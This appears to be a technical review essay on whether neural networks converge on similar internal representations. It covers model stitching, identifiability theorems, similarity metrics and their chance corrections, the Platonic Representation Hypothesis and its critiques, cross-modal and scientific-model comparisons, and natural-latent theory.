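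Model stitching tests whether the upper layers of one network can work with the representation of another. The researcher takes the lower layers of network $A$ and the upper layers of network $B$ and trains a small map $s$ to connect them. The stitching penalty is the error this adds:

$$\mathrm{err}(B_{\text{upper}}\circ s\circ A_{\text{lower}})-\mathrm{err}(B).$$

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, keep $s$ very simple, so that it can align two representations but not improve the model. They consider stitching much better than the similarity scores for comparing representations. Stitching ignores any difference that $s$ can undo and any that has no effect on $B$'s answers.

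A low penalty can mislead, however. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined small image networks at layers that don't correspond. Accuracy was high when the layer from $A$ came later in its network than the receiving layer in $B$, even if the two were far apart. They suspect that $s$ produces a representation that differs from the one $B$ normally receives but happens to lead to the right answers. If so, a low penalty shows only that $A$'s layer contains the information $B$ needs in an easily convertible form, not that the layers are alike.

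### What the training objective determines

Identical outputs leave hidden layers rather free, but they can constrain a network's last layer tightly. A language model turns its last representation $f(x)$ into probabilities by comparing it with a learned vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\!\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form give exactly the same probabilities, their last representations differ only by an invertible linear map. Take two tokens $a$ and $b$, and the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The denominators cancel. Since the ratio is the same in both models, whose functions are $f,g$ and $f^*,g^*$,

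$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)^\top f(x)=\big(g^*(a)-g^*(b)\big)^\top f^*(x).$$

If the last layer has $M$ dimensions, collect $M$ such pairs of tokens and stack the difference vectors as the columns of matrices $L$ and $L^*$. Then $L^\top f(x)=L^{*\top}f^*(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$f(x)=(L^\top)^{-1}L^{*\top}f^*(x).$$

The matrix in front of $f^*(x)$ is the same for every input.

The proof assumes a "diversity condition", which requires more than $M$ possible outputs, with vectors that point in enough different directions. Language models meet it easily because they have tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer dimensions. Roeder and colleagues list GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and some image models among those the theorem covers. The two models may have different architectures, but their last layers must be the same size, and the theorem doesn't apply to earlier layers.

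Two real models never give exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee similar representations. If a classifier is almost certain of the right label for each input, inputs with the same label form a cluster that points towards that label's vector. Rearranging the clusters and their label vectors together, so that different labels become neighbours, keeps the probabilities of the right labels high and changes only the tiny probabilities of wrong labels. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, weights each label by its probability, so it is small between the original and rearranged models. In a simulation, making the label vectors longer reduced the divergence from 0.89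 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the two representations never rose above 0.001.

The evidence that this happens in ordinary training is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with different seeds and found two with nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. However, the divergence between the two was above 1.1, so their outputs were not close. Both also had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, which leaves few places to put each cluster. In other experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations.

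A follow-up locates the problem in the way one measures closeness. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits $f(x)^\top g(y)$, the scores that the model has before it turns them into probabilities. They proved that models with close logits have nearly linearly related last layers. Closeness in KL divergence gives a guarantee only if every label has at least some probability $\tau$, and then

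$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With 50,000 tokens $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of $d_{\text{KL}}$ exceeds 20 million and the guarantee is practically worthless.

The accompanying experiments show that models with close probabilities can have different representations, which a loose bound alone doesn't show. Nielsen and colleagues trained student networks to match either a teacher's probabilities or its logits. On a synthetic task, both kinds of student were 99.9 per cent accurate, but the canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for students that matched its probabilities and 0.999 for those that matched its logits. On pictures of birds, linear classifiers could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's representation, but did only slightly better than guessing on the representations of students that had matched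 its probabilities. Pretraining also works on probabilities, so two language models with similar losses need not support the same probes.

Other features of training can determine what the objective leaves open. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, all perfect solutions with the smallest possible weights have the same hidden geometry up to a rotation, and this geometry reflects the task. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights also forces the representation to reflect the task, but requiring robustness to noise in the inputs or good generalisation does not.

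*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar prediction on linear autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. With weight decay, which keeps pushing the weights towards zero, separate runs reliably agreed on distances once they had about 4,000 training examples. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed at any finite sample size. But when nonlinear image classifiers were trained on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to the prediction.

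### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents the hardest case for anyone inferring a network's internals from its behaviour. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's behaviour on every possible input. Each hidden neuron's activity also forms a picture, and these pictures show the skull taking shape layer by layer.

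One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in regular layers, gave a copy new random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent until it drew the same skull. In the bred network, left–right symmetric patterns appear early, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output. The earlier layers contain a patchwork of unrelated patterns, and changing any one weight distorts the skull.

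The trained network might have the same organisation in rotated coordinates, which would make its single neurons look disordered. Kumar and colleagues reply that many of its patterns are too fine-grained to be mixtures of sensible features. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The bred skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained one still lost its shape. This answers the objection fairly well. It also shows that the networks differ in how their behaviour changes when their weights do. CKA and the neighbour score do not measure this difference, which could matter a great deal when developers fine-tune a model.

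The skull's implications for predictors in general are less clear. The comparison pits breeding against gradient descent, so it doesn't show that two networks trained by gradient descent differ in this way. Reproducing one picture also puts little pressure on a network to reuse its parts, whereas a language model has to compress an enormous amount of text. As evidence from language models, Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got all three wrong with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that it used separate mechanisms for the two sums, but six trials on an old model could equally reflect one unreliable mechanism. They concede that such errors become rarer in larger models, but point out that the skull network makes no errors at all.

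### One ordered family of criteria

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues proposed that studies of convergence conflict because they apply different criteria from one ordered family. A criterion, in their sense, consists of a relation among inputs, such as distances or neighbour sets, a tolerance for disagreement, and a protocol that settles matters such as the choice of layers and the preprocessing. It is stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets it also meets the other. For exact agreement the order includes

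$$\text{distances}\Rightarrow\text{distances up to scale}\Rightarrow\text{order of all distances}\Rightarrow\text{neighbour sets}.$$

Some criteria in this family can't be ranked by strictness. The minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, depends only on the order of the distances. But two networks can have the same spanning tree and different neighbour sets, or the reverse. Mathematicians call this kind of ordered structure a lattice.

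Four studies of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis fall at different points in this ordering. The original hypothesis amounts to agreement on all distances, which is at the top, but its evidence comes from neighbour scores, which are near the bottom. Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance and found that the neighbour score still rose with model size but CKA largely did not. They concluded that only neighbourhoods converge. *Back into Plato's Cave* reported that neighbour agreement collapses when the test set grows, and *Structure over Geometry* reported convergence in spanning trees.

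Shi and colleagues attribute part of the collapse to the size of the test set. With $k$ fixed at 10, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. An input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger set, so the score measures agreement on finer distinctions. When $k$ grew in proportion to the test set, the medians for $k=10$ and $k=100$ stayed within 4 per cent of each other. The chance level also fell as the set grew, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so agreement rose from about twice chance to about fourteen times chance. The spanning-tree result also largely reflects nearest neighbours, since about 88 per cent of the tree links that vision and language models share join an input to its nearest neighbour.

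It is hardly surprising that two networks can pass a weak test and fail a strong one, so the proposal is informative only where it explains particular conflicts. One explanation failed when tested on real networks. It was that networks agree on the order of all distances but stretch them differently, which would lower CKA without changing neighbours. Shi and colleagues proved that this happens for two idealised learners with different objectives, but in real image networks with those objectives, all 64 pairs disagreed even on neighbours. Adding such a stretch to a straight-line fit explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch in distances between pretrained vision and language models.

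The neighbour score also depends on the choice of protocol. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, similarity to vision models at middle depth rose with model size under the original study's preprocessing, with rank correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score. When Shi and colleagues instead only scaled each vector to unit length, using the same models and inputs, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92.

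## Do models trained on different kinds of data converge?

Researchers have put much of their effort into comparing networks trained only on text with networks trained only on photographs, because the two kinds share no training examples. Much of the later dispute is about how to interpret the scores from these comparisons.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. According to Quanta Magazine, the idea took shape in early 2023, when researchers could see that larger models trained on more data did better at many tasks but could not explain why. The paper treats an image and its caption as two projections of the same events, like the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave. A network that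 learns enough from either images or text should therefore recover the structure of the events behind them. The hypothesis claims both that capable networks come to represent things alike and that what they share reflects the world.

Huh and colleagues' first evidence comes from 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training sets. They grouped the models by how many tasks in a standard benchmark each could solve. Models that solved more tasks had higher neighbour scores with one another than the weaker models had among themselves.

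The main experiment compares vision models with language models. A vision model processes a set of images from Wikipedia and a language model processes their captions. The neighbour score compares the images nearest to each image with the captions nearest to its caption. The original experiment used 1,024 image–caption pairs and $k=10$ neighbours, and Gröger and colleagues kept these settings when they later repeated it. Huh and colleagues found that the score rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicts ordinary web text. Better vision models also agreed more with language models. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions, did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

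The highest score was only about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

Some gap is to be expected because images and text carry different information. For example, a photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and the experience of seeing a total solar eclipse is hard to put fully into words. Huh and colleagues suggest that the amount of information the inputs share limits how closely the models' representations can agree. In a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten very detailed captions to various lengths, and the longer versions gave higher agreement with vision models. They also mention that researchers' preferences could contribute to convergence. AI researchers often want systems that perceive and reason as people do, so they may select designs that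 produce humanlike representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

The claim about reality has drawn separate objections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations resemble one another but argues that the proposed endpoint is unclear. A probability distribution over events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This is a fair point about the wording, though Huh and colleagues do offer one concrete candidate, a representation in which two events are similar to the degree that they occur together more often than chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a deeper difficulty, known in philosophy as the disjunction problem. Suppose two networks place photographs of wolves near photographs of huskies. Both may be responding to the shape of the animal, or both to the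 snow behind it. A correlation between their activations does not settle which of these they represent, though this objection does not dispute the first claim, that the networks are alike.

### Translating between text models without a dictionary

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis, restricted to networks with the same objective and modality. It holds that the structure these networks share is distinctive enough that one can learn to translate between two models without seeing the same text in both, much as one can align two unlabeled maps of a coastline by matching the bays and headlands. They tried this with text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector.

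The vec2vec method starts with a million vectors from one model and a million from another, computed from different passages. It trains small networks to map each set into a common space and out again. An adversary is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. Other loss terms penalize changes to a vector after a round trip and changes to the distances between vectors after translation. For one pair of models, removing the round-trip term, the distance term or the adversary in the common space left the translator about as good as random guessing.

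Jha and colleagues then translated the vectors of unseen passages and checked whether the right target was the closest of 8,192 candidates. They translated between five text models built on three pretrained networks (BERT, RoBERTa and T5). When the two models were built on different networks, the right target was closest for 82 to 100 per cent of translated vectors, while untranslated vectors did no better than chance. When both were built on BERT, the untranslated vectors already matched at least 99 per cent of the time, presumably because both models inherited their coordinates from BERT. Only the fourteen translations between different networks are therefore evidence of convergence.

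The matching rate is also more informative than the average similarity between translated and true vectors, which Jha and colleagues report too. For one pair, vec2vec and an older method both had an average similarity of 0.83, but vec2vec found the right target for 84 per cent of passages and the older method for almost none.

How far the shared geometry extends is less certain. The translators learned from questions and Wikipedia passages. On tweets, when the pretrained networks differed, they still found the right target among 800 for 53 to 100 per cent of items. On medical records the rate was 1 to 60 per cent, far above chance (about one in 8,000) but often too low for a usable translation. When translating into CLIP, which learned from images with captions, they found the right target for 0 to 35 per cent of passages. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of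 several attempts for each pair.

The result shows that separately pretrained text models arrange passages in a similar and fairly detailed way. It is much weaker evidence that a predictor trained on non-human data would do the same, since all these models learned from human writing.

### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models partly avoid that problem, because many of them learn from computed physical quantities instead of human writing. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of characters, others take the positions of its atoms in space, and others read protein sequences. Many of the atomic models are trained to predict energies and forces from quantum-mechanical calculations, so they are predictors only in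 a loose sense. The main measure of similarity was a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of items that are neighbours in both representations.

For small molecules, models that take strings as input and models that take atomic positions had more similar representations than the best vision–language pairs in Huh and colleagues' study. For proteins, models that take sequences and models that take folded structures were nearly twice as similar as the best string–position pairs for small molecules. General language models given a molecule's string matched the atomic models about as closely as specialised string models did. When the same language models were instead given a list of atomic coordinates as text, their representations were close to noise.

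The representations were also similarly complex. Edamadaka and colleagues estimated that describing a model's representations of a dataset would take about 5 variables for a collection of small, stable molecules and about 8 to 10 for three more varied collections, with only modest differences between architectures.

As the atomic models became better at predicting the energies of materials, their representations became more similar to the best model's. This looks like the trend in vision and language, but shared training data probably explains part of it. Most of the atomic models learned from a few overlapping datasets, and the best model learned from one of them. On familiar materials, training data affected the representations more than architecture did, since two models with different architectures and the same training data were more alike than two with the same architecture and different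 data.

Two other findings show that accurate models don't always have similar representations, and that similarity doesn't guarantee accuracy. One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but had representations unlike those of the other strong models. It did worse than one of them on a broader set of molecules, so its accuracy may have been narrow. Edamadaka and colleagues also tested models trained mainly on materials on a set of large molecules unlike anything in their training data. Almost all the models performed poorly, and almost all their representations carried nearly the same information, because they had missed the same features. On these inputs the models grouped by architecture instead of by training data. High agreement on unfamiliar inputs can therefore reflect features that the models all miss, rather than convergence on reality.

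### Why wide and deep networks look alike by chance

Larger models tend to be more capable, but they also have more layers and more neurons per layer. Gröger and colleagues showed that either increase can raise a similarity score even when the representations are unrelated.

Width comes first. Take two unrelated networks, and suppose that each neuron's activation has variance one and is uncorrelated with the others in its own network. The numerator of CKA adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. The true covariances are all zero. But an estimate from $n$ inputs typically misses zero by about $1/\sqrt n$, and squared errors cannot cancel. If the networks have $d_x$ and $d_y$ neurons, there are $d_xd_y$ such errors, and the expected total is

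$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \tfrac{1}{n-1}X^\top Y\Big\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_xd_y}{n-1}.$$

When both networks have the same width $d$, and $d$ is well below $n$, the denominator of CKA on the same scale is about $d$, so dividing gives an expected score of about $d/n$ for networks that share nothing. The score grows more slowly for wider networks, but the same calculation still gives about 0.5 when $d=n$ and about 0.9 when $d=8n$. In the comparison of vision and language models, which used 1,024 inputs, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the actual baseline is lower than these figures, but it still rises with width. The neighbour score does not have this problem because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, does not depend on $d$.

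Depth adds a second kind of inflation. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so researchers usually compare all pairs of layers and report the best score. Two networks with 12 and 40 layers give 480 chances to find a high one. Gröger and colleagues proved that, when the networks are unrelated, the expected maximum over $M$ layer pairs is at most

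$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ measures how much chance scores vary, and $C$ is a constant. This is an upper limit, but in simulations with random data the best score did rise with the number of layers. Deep networks are usually wide too, so the two effects compound.

Their remedy is to measure chance directly. They keep the images in order, shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner, and compute the score again. Shuffling leaves each network's own geometry intact and destroys only the correspondence between them. After several hundred shuffles they take $\tau$, the value that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the observed score $s$:

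$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 thus becomes 0.2, and a raw score below the threshold becomes 0. A further correction for depth applies the same shuffle to every layer, finds the best layer pair for that shuffle, and compares the observed best score with the best scores from the shuffles. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum would still favour deeper networks.

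Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. They tested how strongly each measure correlates with the language model's capability before and after the correction.

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, already adjusted for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
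| Neighbour score, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears. A correlation of 0.45 remains, but the second row suggests that it may result from an imperfect correction. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise says that the link between performance and similarity is limited to the neighbour score.

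The correction weakens the trend but leaves much of the similarity. All 204 pairs remain significantly more similar than chance on both global and local measures. Vision and language models therefore share some large-scale structure, but there is little evidence that better language models share more of it.

Gröger and colleagues then tested whether the local agreement extends to distances, using a version of CKA that responds only to very close points and to how close they are. With the narrowest setting, most pairs of models agreed no better than chance. The models agreed on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. The researchers therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, and its name alludes to Aristotle's account of relations,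 as opposed to Plato's ideal forms. The researchers found the same pattern between language models and video models, although agreement rose clearly with language-model capability only for the larger video models.

### What happens with fifteen million items

An item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 others may not be very close to it. If the collection contains only a dozen vehicles, a car's nearest neighbours will be other vehicles in both a vision model and a language model, because nothing else in the collection is closer. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour may be another car photographed from the same angle in the vision model, and a caption about the same make of car in the language model. Both matches are reasonable, but the models no longer agree on the nearest neighbour.

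In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarging the gallery, the collection searched for neighbours. When the gallery grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion weights, fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Most of the matches that remained in the larger galleries were near-copies of the same picture that their filter had missed.

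A larger gallery makes the task harder for any two models, so the fall alone would prove little. But pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same large galleries. Two models of one modality can therefore agree on quite fine distinctions, and the collapse is specific to the comparison across modalities. (Some of these same-modality pairs are close relatives, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, so their agreement partly reflects a shared recipe and corpus.)

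The score of 0.008 is still far above chance. With ten neighbours among 15 million candidates, the expected chance score is less than one in a million, so the observed agreement is about 12,000 times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues give a lower figure, about 800 times, and argue that chance is the wrong comparison. Two identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score of about 1 per cent indicates a partial resemblance, however far above chance it is.

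Koepke and colleagues' most important argument concerns the Aristotelian hypothesis. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1 per cent of the gallery. When they let the number of neighbours grow with the gallery, so that $k=n/100$, agreement between vision and language stayed stable up to 15 million items. At that size each item has 150,000 "neighbours", so being a neighbour is more like belonging to the same broad category than being close in the ordinary sense. They conclude that the local agreement that survived Gröger's correction was coarse all along.

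The stability at $k=n/100$ is evidence both for and against the hypothesis. It shows that the agreement in the original experiment was not an accident of a small test set, and Koepke and colleagues found the same stability when they compared text with video and text with audio. In a gallery of a million items, agreement no longer rose with language-model quality at $k=10$, but it did at $k=n/100$. So better language models do seem to form broad groupings more like those of vision models. But the results from larger galleries undermine the inference from agreement on groupings to agreement on detail. Koepke and colleagues go further and describe the neighbour agreement and the global similarity as two views of the same coarse overlap, but this does not explain why only one of them keeps its trend after correction for chance.

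They also checked whether the original trend holds for newer language models. They ran 55 models on the original 1,024 pairs, fitted a line to the models that Huh and colleagues had used, and tested how well it predicted the agreement of stronger models. The line failed on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) between −1.75 and −0.58. A negative value means that guessing the average would have been more accurate. The stronger models had stopped coming closer to DINOv2. Post-training doesn't explain this, because the line fit even worse when only base models were included.

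However, the saturation depends on how one measures capability. On the two measures closest to plain text prediction, the old line still explained 30 and 49 per cent of the variation among newer models. The language models improved while the vision models stayed the same, so a better vision model might still raise the ceiling, although even the largest version of DINOv2 gave the same result. It is therefore too early to say that convergence has stopped.

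Another part of the fall in agreement comes from the test itself. The original data pair each image with one caption, although many captions can fit one image and many images can fit one caption. Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with 11 captions for each image and another with 12 images for each text. As they added alternatives in only one modality, the neighbour score fell, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. The nearest image to a given image was often another illustration of the same text, while the nearest text described something else. A falling score in such data may reflect how densely each modality is sampled, so it is not evidence that the models disagree.

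The average score for two models also hides large differences between items. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) used the same 1,024 pairs. They rotated the representations of four vision models to align them as closely as possible, then measured how far the models were from their consensus on each image. On images where the vision models agreed with one another, their agreement with language models was up to twice as high as on images where they did not. Dropping the quarter of images with the most disagreement raised the score for every pair of models. Hosseini and colleagues have not identified what distinguishes the two sorts of image. Perhaps images with one obvious subject leave less room for different interpretations.

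### Broad categories and fine order

The disagreement over details could be due to incomplete captions. If a caption never mentions a dog's pose, a language model cannot group dogs by pose. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having a model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from the ImageNet collection. Longer captions did bring language models closer to vision models, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models. Missing information therefore explains part of the gap but probably not all of it, although even a 500-word caption leaves out much of what a photograph shows.

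The size of the remaining gap depended on the measure. On CKA, which mostly reflects the main directions of variation, vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between vision models. On RSA, which compares the order of all distances, they reached only 51 to 58 per cent. Koepke and colleagues then reduced every representation to the few directions along which it varies most. RSA between vision and language models was highest, at 0.75, with three directions, and fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the rest. The smaller directions carried structure rather than noise, and each model ordered it consistently, but the two modalities ordered it differently.

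These results fairly clearly support agreement between vision and language models on broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues replaced each category with its average, which left only the layout of the categories, RSA between vision and language was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Their claim that the gap is widest for the finest distinctions fits the numbers less well. Within single categories, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of that between vision models, a much higher proportion than for the order of all distances. Since almost all pairs in that overall order come from different categories, much of the disagreement must be about how individual images relate across categories, which averaging hides. The evidence so far shows that text and image models sort things into much the same broad categories and arrange those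 categories similarly. The order of individual items within a category is partly shared and partly specific to the modality.

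## Arguments that prediction leads to shared concepts

Text and image models might agree on broad categories because any good predictor of the world needs them. They might also agree because people had those categories in mind when they wrote the captions and took the photographs, or because all the models are neural networks with the same learning biases (tendencies for training to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well). Similarity scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. Some researchers have therefore argued from general principles that accurate prediction itself leads to shared concepts, but some of their premises are much safer to assume than others.

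### Tasks, size and simplicity

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks should become more alike as developers scale them up. One is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. A representation used only to separate aquatic animals from land animals can discard almost everything else about them, but it must keep more if it is also used to judge their size, diet and kinship. Predicting text amounts to many tasks, because the next word may depend on grammar, arithmetic or somebody's motives.

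But the solutions that remain as tasks are added need not be similar. If each new task ruled out half the candidates, twenty tasks would leave about one in a million, and those could still differ greatly. Some differences would remain after any number of tasks. For instance, applying an invertible linear map to a representation preserves every answer that a linear function could read from it, but can change which inputs are neighbours. The tasks alone therefore cannot determine the neighbourhoods that Huh and colleagues measured. Huh and colleagues also accept that their argument covers only systems that do many things well. A network that predicts protein structures may share very little with one that keeps a car in its lane, and a narrow system may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

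In their argument from size, Huh and colleagues assume that the usual training objectives have a best representation. Small networks cannot express it, so they learn different approximations. Large networks can, whatever their architecture, so they should all end up close to it. This works only if the best representation is more or less unique and is similar across objectives. Roeder and colleagues' theorem supports uniqueness, up to a linear map, for a language model's last layer, but earlier layers may have many equally good solutions. A larger network also has more ways of computing the same outputs. Huh and colleagues raise this problem themselves, asking what would stop a network with billions of weights from learning a needlessly complicated representation unlike any other network's.

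They answer that deep networks tend to find simple fits to the data, and that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. Developers create some of it deliberately, for instance through weight decay, but gradient descent also seems to lead to simple functions without such measures. The argument depends most on this premise, because without it neither the number of tasks nor the size of the network would lead to a single solution. The experimental evidence for it is mixed. Weight decay made separate runs of Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoders agree, which fits the premise, but their image classifiers agreed without it. The network that Kumar and colleagues trained to draw a skull learned a disorderly solution, although a much tidier one existed.

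What is simple for one architecture can also be complicated for another. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, so it can represent repeated textures more easily than overall shape. If most developers use similar architectures and optimisers, a common simplicity bias could make their networks agree even if the simple solution doesn't match the world. Huh and colleagues connect simplicity to reality by supposing that the fundamental laws of nature are simple. Even if they are, the simplest account of marriage or inflation may not be the correct one.

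### What contrastive learners recover

Huh and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised world, a network trained on images and one trained on text would learn the same representation. This world is a sequence of discrete events, each of which produces one image and one sentence. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that two observations from the same short stretch of time are $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ be the frequency of $a$ on its own.

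A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations, some from the same stretch of time and some put together at random, and learns to tell which are which. It gives every observation a vector $f(a)$ and scores a pair by the inner product of the two vectors. By Bayes' rule, the best possible score is

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,$$

where $c$ is the same for all pairs. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of $a$ and $b$. Suppose that waves and sand each make up 1 per cent of observations, and that 0.2 per cent of the pairs consist of waves and sand. That is 20 times what chance would give, so their PMI is $\log 20$, or about 3.

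Each event has exactly one image and one sentence, so two images occur together as often as the events they depict, and so do the two corresponding sentences. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is therefore the same in both modalities. This gives a perfect image learner and a perfect text learner the same inner products, up to a constant. The constant cancels out of the distances, so the distance between any two events is the same for both learners.

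The result depends on several assumptions. The least realistic is that observation loses no information, since photographs and captions record different things. The two learners must also encounter the same events equally often, but people photograph weddings far more often than tax returns. The proof covers contrastive learners, while most language models predict the next token. Huh and colleagues cite work in which predictive learners also learn co-occurrence, but that work does not prove that they learn the same distances.

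A more technical assumption is that vectors with the required inner products exist, which is not true for every table of PMI values. Huh and colleagues proved that such vectors exist under a smoothness condition. Among other things, the condition requires that two different events never occur together more often than chance, so waves and sand would violate it. The researchers call the condition somewhat strict and expect that a looser one would be enough, since networks can converge without an exact fit.

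Huh and colleagues also tested the idea on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, calculated the PMI, and arranged the colours in three dimensions to match. They then did the same with the distances between a language model's vectors for 20 colour words. Both arrangements looked roughly like CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances look like roughly equal differences to a human viewer. The resemblance is suggestive, but they judged it by eye, after rotating and scaling each arrangement to fit. Much of the comparison also depends on human perception. CIELAB is a model of human vision, cameras record the three bands of light that human eyes distinguish, and the position of each colour word came from 51 people who named colour samples.

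Even if every assumption held, the two learners would recover patterns of co-occurrence in their data, not an ideal object behind it. *Reality and Practice* therefore proposes a reading based on the later Wittgenstein, in which categories are useful compressions that people maintain through shared practice, within limits set by physics. Networks would then converge on that practice as it was at one time, and it may change. Huh and colleagues come close to granting this when they discuss social bias, since they expect larger models to amplify the biases in their data less and reflect them more accurately. Such models would be converging on the data, including its biases.

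### Natural latents and the coin

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, starts from the structure of the world instead of the training of networks. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as he set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), combines two claims. The first is that the physical world abstracts well, meaning that only a small summary of a system usually matters to things far away from it, and that these summaries are the concepts people typically use. For example, almost all that matters about a gear to the rest of a clock is its angle. The second claim is that a wide variety of cognitive systems will learn approximately the same summaries.

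Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave conditions under which one agent's concept must be expressible in another's terms. Take two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a latent variable $\Lambda$, which an agent infers instead of observing directly. $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation if it accounts for everything the parts have in common, so that they are independent once its value is known:

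$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

The variable $\Lambda$ satisfies redundancy if either part alone determines it, so that $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. A thermometer in any sizeable region gives nearly the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the exact positions of molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about those in a distant one.

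The central theorem is that a variable $\Lambda$ that satisfies mediation determines every variable $\Lambda'$ that satisfies redundancy. The exact case has a short proof. Given the value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent by mediation, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both equal $\Lambda'$ by redundancy, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. $\Lambda'$ therefore has just one possible value for each value of $\Lambda$.

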